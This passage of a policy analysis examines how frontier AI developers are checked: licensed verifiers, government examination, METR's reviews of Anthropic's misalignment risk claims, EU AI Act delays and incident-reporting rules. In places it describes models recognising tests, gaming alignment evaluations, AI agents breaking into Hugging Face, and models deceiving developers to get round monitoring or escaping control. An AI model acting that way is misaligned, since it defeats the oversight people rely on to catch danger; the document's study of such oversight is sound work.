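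Another clause has the opposite effect because it protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Suppose a verifier carelessly overlooks a flaw, and a cyberattack by the model destroys $5 billion of property without injuring anyone. The owners could not sue the verifier. After a death or serious injury, victims could sue, but they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

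One argument for giving verifiers immunity is that no small firm could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and few might apply for a licence without protection. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners check the same risks, then reduce it once the public depends mainly on private verifiers. It warns against "a robust IVO market that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct" (IVOs are the bill's independent verification organisations). ARI's approach seems better, because the threat of a lawsuit matters most when nobody else is checking the same risks.

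OpenAI supports the bill's audits, which suggests that a leading developer considers outside checks workable. Its support is weaker evidence that the audits would make its models safer, because the bill would let OpenAI choose and pay its own auditors and would not by itself fine the company for failing to fix a weakness that poses no imminent risk.

Another criticism is that verifiers might compete to be lenient, as private building certifiers did in New Zealand. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge private regulators by their results. That works for frequent harms such as workplace injuries, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have more of them. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier and an excellent one could have identical records for ten years. The government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it hoped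 to obtain by licensing them.

### Examination by the government

ARI would have the government check compliance from the start. One federal team would test models against current standards and the thresholds in each developer's framework. Another would continuously examine the company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. ARI wants both because each can find violations that the other would miss. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, while an examination can show that the developer never ran a test it had promised.

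Private verifiers could join later, one type of risk at a time, once an official certifies that enough qualified ones exist. At first, the developer would choose a verifier to work alongside the government's examiners. In the last stage, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, and a large difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would still do some examinations itself so that its staff stay skilled enough to check the verifiers' work. Only the government would impose penalties. If the parties disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled it.

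ARI expects the government to run short of time rather than skill. Its plan covers five types of risk, so six developers would need 30 examinations per cycle, or 60 once each type has two examiners.

Government examiners have no commercial reason to please a developer, but they may hope to work for one later. ARI would restrict such moves. Examiners can also come under political pressure. Using private verifiers and requiring published standards both offer some protection against a government that wants to favour or punish a particular company. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

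| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the checker | What the checker sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The public | The law assigns the job | Documents and answers; the model and its source code if needed | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |
| Annual audit (FRONTIER Act version) | The developer | The developer | Records, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | A published summary; the Attorney General may sue |
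| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The developer must respond; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |
| Government examination (ARI) | The government; developers pay into a common fund for private verifiers | The government at first; later the developer picks one examiner per risk | The models and the company's safety practices | Government penalties; a halt while a safeguard is in dispute |

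### METR's review of Anthropic

A voluntary review in October 2026 shows roughly what a judgement of adequacy looks like. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. In the section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

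The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use in secret, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment running through their behaviour without anyone knowing. It also argues that, even if that is wrong, its monitoring and security are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The section lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the section includes its review.

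Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing.

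The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

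These conclusions are compatible. An inspector might agree that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, but find the engineer's load calculations useless. Those calculations wouldn't justify sending a lorry across it. Similarly, the reason Jurkovic and colleagues give for thinking that the July models were safe enough will stop applying once Anthropic's models become capable enough.

A law therefore has to say whether the checker should pass any developer whose risk is low, or only one that has shown its risk is low. Anthropic would pass the first test but probably fail the second. Britain's offshore regulator applies the second test and sends back weak safety cases. That test seems better for frontier AI too, since the developer would have to improve its methods before it needs them.

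METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's original evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. A checker who reviews only the developer's documents could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk, which is a good argument for giving checkers the right to run their own tests.

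### More access and heavy redactions

The reviewers have since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

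Giving an assessor access does not by itself tell the public very much. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a respectable safety reason, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what they are taking on trust.

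A regulator could solve part of this problem by reading the full evidence in confidence. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a verifier's unredacted assessment on request. If an official thought a developer had removed too much from the public version, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redactions were justified.

### Who can be independent

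Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says money from a common pool or government would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has its own reasons to avoid a finding that would keep a new model off the market.

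METR's ties to AI companies are more personal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with connections like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The October terms address only some of this criticism, because access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. A legal right of access would fix that, and both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan include one.

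METR's critical reviews suggest that a body with close ties to a developer can still be frank, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the overall risk was low. Nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a model.

ARI proposes several remedies for financial conflicts of interest. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. Verifiers and government examiners would rotate between companies, and rules would limit their moves to jobs at developers they had checked. A cap would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer.

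The cap on revenue from one client is hard to apply in such a small market. If five developers pay equal fees, a verifier that works only on frontier AI and serves all five gets 20% of its revenue from each, so a cap below 20% would disqualify it. A higher cap would let it keep working but leave it with a lot to lose from upsetting one client. Letting the regulator assign verifiers is probably more effective, because a developer can't then punish a critical verifier by hiring another. ARI would have the regulator assign only one of the two verifiers, and only in the final phase, but that rule could apply from the beginning.

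### Too few auditors and no agreed criteria

ARI says no healthy market for verifiers exists today. People who can judge a frontier model's safety case mostly work for developers, a few nonprofits or government test centres, and all of these employers want more of them. The FRONTIER Act would make some allowance for this shortage by letting a verifier subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for it. A large auditing firm could then bring in biologists to assess the tests for biological weapons risks. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether enough verifiers exist and how independent they are.

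The bill would also delay the duty to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that can take on a client. This spares developers a duty they couldn't meet, but if no applicant qualifies for a license, the duty never begins. ARI's plan avoids that gap because government examiners start work whether or not a private market for verifiers appears.

Illinois has no such fallback for its audits. Large accounting firms could supply enough people by 2028, and they are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures. But they may treat a safety framework as a list of documents to collect, much as early audits treated American offshore oil programmes.

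Auditors also need standards to audit against. The FRONTIER Act tells them to follow "generally accepted" approaches and best practices. Financial auditors have built these up over many decades, but no equivalent exists for judging whether a model might resist human control. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature. She finds companies' claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove. For instance, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

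Cotra proposes that outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could take part in setting standards. Outsiders could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent complete openness.

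ARI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both want to start checking compliance before the methods for doing so are settled. Under the Act, each verifier would propose its own criteria when it applies for a licence, so several approaches could be used at the same time until experience shows which is best. Developers would have less certainty, because two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. ARI would instead have the regulator set one minimum standard for everyone and raise it as knowledge improves. That would be clearer, but a mistake by the regulator would do more damage.

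Cotra's objection is strongest against judgements about whether safeguards are adequate. An auditor doesn't need a science of misalignment to find out whether a promised test took place, who approved the release, or whether a former employee can still access the model's weights. Annual audits could begin with questions like these. Until better methods exist, auditors who judge whether the safeguards are good enough should give their reasons and as much of the evidence as the developer can safely release, and officials should treat the judgement as an expert opinion that a better test could overturn.

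## Setting dates and changing the rules

A legislature usually sets the start date for a duty before anyone knows when the necessary tests, auditors and standards will be ready. The EU did this for two sets of rules in its AI Act. It kept the date for general-purpose models but had to move the date for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. The high-risk rules cover far more companies than the few frontier developers, but a deadline for frontier rules could also have to move if the means of compliance aren't ready.

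### The date that held

In July 2025 a group of 50 European business leaders asked the EU to postpone its rules on general-purpose models and high-risk AI by two years, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August, and the code of practice was already two months late. The EU kept the August start date, and the final code came out about three weeks before it.

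Such short notice was tolerable mainly because the rules took effect in stages. The AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026 and spent the first year supporting companies, collecting information and holding compliance talks, according to Wilson Sonsini. Older models have until August 2027, which probably does little harm, since developers replace most of their leading models well within two years. Models with public weights are an exception, because people can keep using them indefinitely.

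The drawback of this arrangement was that for a year the AI Office could not act if a developer neglected its new duties.

### The date that moved

The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Companies expected to follow harmonised standards, because systems that meet them are presumed to comply with the rules. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, to write these standards. They were due in August 2025, but in April 2025 Kroet reported that they would not be ready until 2026.

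Many national governments were late too, missing an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would apply the act. Without those authorities, nobody could approve the private bodies that must certify some high-risk products. The head of those bodies' trade association made this point in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, and any comments on it would be left for the next version. Even with these measures, the target for finishing was the last quarter of 2026, after the first duties were due to begin.

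Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay partly to the scale of the work and partly to heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation. The standards also have to serve fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that a standard that works for one field is therefore "close to meaningless for another".

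The Commission proposed new dates on 19 November 2025. The EU separated this proposal from a larger package and hurried it through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is commonly called the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
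|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 (stand-alone); 2 August 2027 (built into products) |
| Current start | Unchanged | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| Main aid to compliance | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
| When it was due | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| When it arrived | July 2025 | Still incomplete in September 2026 |
| Products already on the market | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |

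The standards could still miss the new dates. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission has to check it against the act before the standard can give companies a presumption of conformity. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has also called for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026, published on 27 November).

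### What the delay cost, and whom it rewarded

For eight months, companies didn't know whether their duties would begin in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that the proposed delay was slowing investment in compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. Some companies had also paid to train staff because they had a duty to ensure "AI literacy". The same amendment reduced this to a duty to support it.

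*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Companies that had already prepared could not recover what they had spent. Suppose one had hired ten compliance staff at a total cost of €1 million a year. Keeping them for the extra 16 months would cost about €1.3 million, while a rival that had hired nobody would pay nothing. The early company's staff could still do useful work in that time, since the delay does not materially reduce the work required, according to White & Case.

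Critics thought the delay rewarded companies for being unprepared. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the act generally exempts systems that reach the market before the rules apply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, gave the example of hiring software, which may stay exempt indefinitely if a company launches it before 2 December 2027 and doesn't substantially alter it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most duties.

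The AI Omnibus makes the exemption quite generous. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Most software changes often, so many exemptions may be short. But a company could also put off improvements to keep its exemption, which a safety law shouldn't encourage.

By November 2025, some delay was hard to avoid. A year without fines, which had worked for general-purpose models, would not have helped a company that needed a certificate from a body no government had approved. The indefinite exemption for existing high-risk systems was a separate choice. The EU could have set a final date for them to comply, as it did for older general-purpose models, which would have made early preparation more useful.

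### A fixed date or a condition

Under the Commission's original proposal, the rules for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and the rules for AI in products would have begun twelve months after. If the confirmation never came, the rules would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

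This seems fair, because nobody has to comply before the tools exist. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the link to standards, according to Niestadt. But CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the arrangement a "moving target", since the Commission could start the clock early. BVDW, a German digital-industry association, supported the link in principle but said the mechanism made planning hard. It also asked that Commission guidelines alone not be enough to trigger the rules.

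The Council and Parliament were probably right to remove the condition and fix the two latest possible dates as the actual ones. A conditional date gives companies a reason to slow down the standards they help write, and it leaves everyone else unsure when the rules will apply. But a fixed date may arrive before the tools companies need to comply are ready. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noted after the political agreement that companies still depended on measures that officials had yet to finish.

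A legislature can reduce the risk of a duty starting before the compliance tools are ready by setting an earlier deadline for the tools and specifying what happens if they are late. Giving the regulator a power to fill the gap isn't enough, because its work can be delayed too. The European Commission could have written "common specifications" for high-risk systems in place of the missing standards, but the AI Omnibus lists these among the delayed items. It would be safer if the regulator's interim guidance automatically became a recognised way to comply when no standard exists a year before the duty begins, and remained one until a standard is ready. The regulator would have to publish that guidance in draft well beforehand.

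Duties that need no new tools can start first. For example, a developer can report a theft of model weights before a testing standard exists. Illinois sensibly starts some duties a year before its audits.

The proposed FRONTIER Act could repeat Europe's mistake. Under the bill, a large developer's safety framework would have to meet minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write within 180 days. If the Under Secretary missed that deadline and the duty had already taken effect, developers would have to meet requirements that did not yet exist.

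### How many models appear during one amendment

The AI Omnibus also shows roughly how quickly a legislature can change a law when it is in a hurry. If six developers each release four models a year, as assumed earlier, a new model appears about every 15 days.

| Date | Step | Days since the start | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | Commission calls for evidence | 0 | 0 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes its proposal | 64 | 4 |
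| 13 March 2026 | Council agrees its position | 178 | 12 |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts the final text | 286 | 19 |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendment takes effect | 314 | 21 |

All 21 models would have come out under the old text. This was also a fast case, because lawmakers were working to a deadline. Even so, Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described publication as coming "at the very last minute". The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, long enough for nearly 80 releases at the same rate.

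Most of these 21 models might have raised no new problem. But if the third one did, the law would not have covered it through the next 18 releases. That delay is the argument for letting someone other than the legislature change the details.

### Rules written by an agency

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write three rules within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, another would govern licensing of independent verifiers, and the third would define when a model or framework has changed enough to trigger further duties. At the rate assumed above, about 12 models would come out in those 180 days.

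The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing each rule. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned explanation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can also overturn a new rule, and the agency then can't issue one that is substantially the same. These limits protect companies from arbitrary rules, but they also give a rule's opponents several chances to delay it.

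In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He could try this because the bill was still pending. Had the act already been law, an agency with power over the minimum content of frameworks might have been able to require containment plans by rule, without asking Congress to amend it.

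The same power can weaken a duty. A later Under Secretary could replace "outside experts must test the safeguards" with "the developer must consider outside testing", and few people would notice such a small change in a long technical rule. The Under Secretary would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the appointment, so a new administration could change the rules.

European law limits such powers more tightly. The Commission can use a delegated act only to supplement or amend "non-essential" elements of a law, and either the Parliament or the Council can block it, normally within three months. The AI Omnibus lets the Commission switch off some of the AI Act's requirements for products where other EU laws already protect people equally well, but the Commission must ensure that the overall level of protection does not fall. This further limit is useful because opponents can argue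 that a change fails a stated test, not just that it is bad policy.

### Scheduled reviews

A review forces someone to look at a law before it fails, but nobody has to act on the findings. California's legislature can ignore the yearly advice on SB 53's definitions. Even if lawmakers acted at once on the first advice, due by 1 January 2027, an ordinary bill would probably take effect on 1 January 2028, about 24 releases later. Nobody is required to give similar advice on whether the ten topics in a safety framework are still the right ones.

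The European code of practice is easier to revise because no legislature has to vote on it, but signatories can decline a stricter version. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage reviews of the code as standards emerge, but the Act sets no schedule for them.

ARI would give reviews more force. Its blueprint for a federal law would have the regulator update binding minimum standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' existing practices, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could add new types of risk, but it could not remove any listed in the statute or set a standard that gives the public a smaller margin of safety than the previous one. These limits are the most direct protection against quiet weakening of the rules in any of these proposals.

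A ratchet also preserves mistakes, because developers might have to keep running a required test that turned out to be useless. ARI tries to avoid this by allowing technical requirements to loosen when safety science improves, provided the margin of safety stays the same. But someone would have to measure that margin, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how hard that is for even one company. Regulators may also hesitate to raise a standard if they can't lower it later.

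Because a fixed review cycle may be too slow, ARI's blueprint would have developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and within four business days of discovering a material change. A sudden jump in automation would be a sign to the regulator that new abilities might arrive before the next review.

### Expiry dates

ARI would have its whole regime end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Each part would be reviewed in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on each part before the end. The expiry date is meant to make Congress decide whether the regime as a whole should continue. It would come too late to keep technical details current, since about 216 models would come out in nine years at the assumed rate.

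However, a law with an expiry date can lapse without anyone having judged it a failure. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to have security plans against terrorism. One senator objected to passing the extension quickly, and the programme lapsed. A company that opposed frontier regulation would only need a similar objection in the ninth year, which is easier than winning a vote for repeal. Developers might also stop investing in compliance as the expiry date approached. Some European companies did this when a delay looked likely.

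A safer version would keep the existing duties in force while Congress considered the reviews, perhaps with a guaranteed vote in both chambers. Automatic expiry suits emergency powers better. If a 45-day order suspending a model lapses by mistake, the government can issue a new one based on new evidence, and the ordinary duties still apply in the meantime.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a version of this problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. That suits a pacemaker better than software its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things in a plan:

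1. A description of each planned change, including whether the software will make it automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. A protocol for carrying it out, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their passing scores, and how users will learn of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

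For example, the plan for a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it still catches at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. The maker can release that update without another submission, but has to document that it followed the plan. If the plan doesn't mention children, the maker needs a new review before using the program on them.

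This lets the company make changes faster and know in advance which ones it will be free to make. But a vaguely worded plan could be misused. A plan that allowed "improvements to performance" would permit almost any change, so the FDA wants planned changes to be specific enough to test.

The idea doesn't transfer well to new frontier models. A stroke detector has one purpose, and its maker can say beforehand what a better version would do, but a frontier developer often has to test a new model to learn what it can do. The state laws also have no approval step that a developer could attach a plan to.

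A plan agreed in advance would work better for changes to safety frameworks. For example, the regulator could agree that a developer may replace one test for biological risk with another whenever the new test catches at least as many models deliberately made dangerous for testing. The developer could then make the change the same day. Changes outside the plan would go through the 30-day notice period suggested earlier for weakened promises. The regulator would then spend its time on the changes most likely to matter.

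### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, propose that a legislature could pass a rule now and have it take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an "automatability trigger". They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and filing reports, which would lower the cost of regulating. O'Keefe and Frazier say they generally disagree with each other about how much to regulate AI, and the proposal is partly an attempt to give each side something.

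Their example is a ban on exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that could raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halve the cost of doing so. Human experts do much of this testing today, which a small company might be unable to afford. So the ban would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system met four conditions. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the numbers only as placeholders:

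- it can tell whether the ban covers a given model
- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- every company can buy it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per test
- it produces a summary that a person can easily check

The trigger caps compliance costs for every company, whereas a compute threshold is only meant to spare the small ones. The trigger also gives software companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. Once a tool exists, the law could treat its proper use as evidence of compliance. Later rule changes would also cost less, because companies could update the tool instead of retraining their staff.

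This approach works only if the tool is ready before the danger appears. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that it might not be, in which case the rule would take effect too late. There is no strong reason to expect the tool to come first. A model can become able to help with a pathogen before anyone has built a reliable and cheap test for that ability, and the test may well be harder to develop than the ability itself.

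The accuracy condition is also much harder to meet than it looks. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 of them and see it catch every one, because a tool with a 1% miss rate has roughly a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Nobody has 300 independently built models that are known to be dangerous. Testers could make 300 variants of a few models, but a tool that catches them all may still miss a new kind. Depending on how strict the Secretary is, he or she might never be able to declare the condition met, or could declare it met on weak evidence.

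Some compliance costs won't fall however good AI becomes. O'Keefe and Frazier mention physical security, tests that need human participants, and any rule that makes a company wait, such as a six-month delay before releasing weights. Automated compliance tools may also be hard to trust. O'Keefe and Frazier want them to resist manipulation by the companies using them, but a tool built on a frontier model might share the faults of the model it is examining.

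Legally, the trigger resembles the conditional date that the EU's Council and Parliament rejected, except that the Commission's version included a latest date and the trigger has none. Adding one would prevent the worst outcome, in which the rule never takes effect. The proposal makes more sense for small developers than for large ones. A company that spends billions on AI can pay human experts to test for pathogen risk now, so waiting for a $10,000 tool would save it relatively little and could expose the public to considerable risk. A legislature could apply a duty to the largest developers from a fixed date and use the trigger to decide when it extends to smaller ones.

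### Weakening and churn

| Way of changing or starting a duty | Time, and releases at 24 a year | Main legal limit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by the legislature | 314 days in a fast EU case; 21 | Constitution or treaties | Too slow; reopens settled questions |
| Agency rule (FRONTIER Act) | 180 days; 12 | The statute, public comment and the courts | A later official weakens it |
| Review with advice (California) | About a year after the advice; 24 | The legislature must act | Nobody acts |
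| Expiry (ARI) | Nine years; 216 | Congress must vote to renew | A useful law lapses by default |
| Change plan (FDA) | Immediate once approved; 0 | Only the changes listed | A vague plan permits anything |
| Automatability trigger | Unknown | An official must find that the conditions hold | The rule starts too late or never |

The faster a mechanism is, the easier it is to weaken a duty without much debate. Even a full amendment can weaken duties this way. The Commission called its changes in the AI Omnibus "technical" and carried out no separate impact assessment, although Niestadt notes that EU guidelines require one where the Commission has a choice of policies. Soares cites campaigners who found that business groups accounted for 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16%. The amendment also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that create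 sexual images of people without their consent. But a company or campaigner who cared about only one provision had to keep track of them all.

Frequent changes cause a different problem, even when each one is an improvement. If a developer needs four months to adapt its procedures to a new rule and the rules change every six months, it spends two-thirds of its time adapting, and its staff may never get good at following any version. With one change a year, it spends a third of its time adapting. The nuclear regulator's quick amendment of Part 53 shows that this pace is possible.

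An agency can limit how often its rules change by bringing ordinary changes into force on one date each year. Britain has long brought many business regulations into force on either 6 April or 1 October. For frontier AI, the agency could publish the changes four months beforehand, mark any that loosen a duty, and give its reasons for those separately. If a model was already in final testing, its developer could finish under the old rules unless the change dealt with a serious new danger.

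If the agency learned from a new model that a required safeguard no longer worked, it should be able to tighten the duty within days instead of waiting for the annual date. The temporary rule could last six months, long enough for the agency to take comments and decide whether to make it permanent. The agency has much less need for this shortcut when loosening a duty, because a developer burdened by an outdated test can ask for an individual exemption while the agency reviews the rule.

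## Complying with several laws at once

A company that offers the same frontier model in California, New York, Illinois and Europe must follow four sets of duties, each of which can change independently. Incident reporting illustrates the difficulty. Legislators can write this duty as a prescriptive rule more easily than any other, because a law can specify the report's deadline, recipient and contents.

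California, New York and Illinois require almost the same report: the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short, plain description. The duty applies to every frontier developer, although in New York and Illinois only large ones face fines for failing to report. The deadlines differ more. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the copy of its reporting rules on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Governor Hochul proposed the same period for New York, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators shortened it to 72 hours. They also required developers to report once they reasonably believe an incident has happened. Illinois later adopted both changes.

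The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets four specific deadlines for these reports, depending on the kind of harm.

| Regime | The period starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state office that runs the RAISE Act |
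| Illinois | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU code | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

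The New York law places its office in the Department of Financial Services, and Chip Dispatch names DIGIT as the body that will run the act. All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### What counts as an incident

The states' definitions differ from Europe's much more than their deadlines do. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes California's wording on stolen weights, which counts a theft only if it "results in death, bodily injury" or harm from a catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois act passed by the Illinois General Assembly list four kinds of critical safety incident:

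- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

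So if a thief copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would have no duty to tell any of the three states until someone was hurt. The EU code, by contrast, lists the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that hasn't signed the code has more room to argue that it need not report a theft, because the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property.

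The 24-hour rule does little to fill the gap. It is meant to warn the authorities before people get hurt, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft doesn't count as one until it has hurt someone.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office published, would remove the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must cause injury before developers have to report them. Developers would have to report to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident had occurred.

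| Event | The three states | EU code | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same theft, after which somebody gets hurt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A frontier model escapes control, nobody hurt | No | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer in real use, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
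| Theft of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes | No |
| A criminal uses a model to destroy $300 million of property, nobody hurt | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

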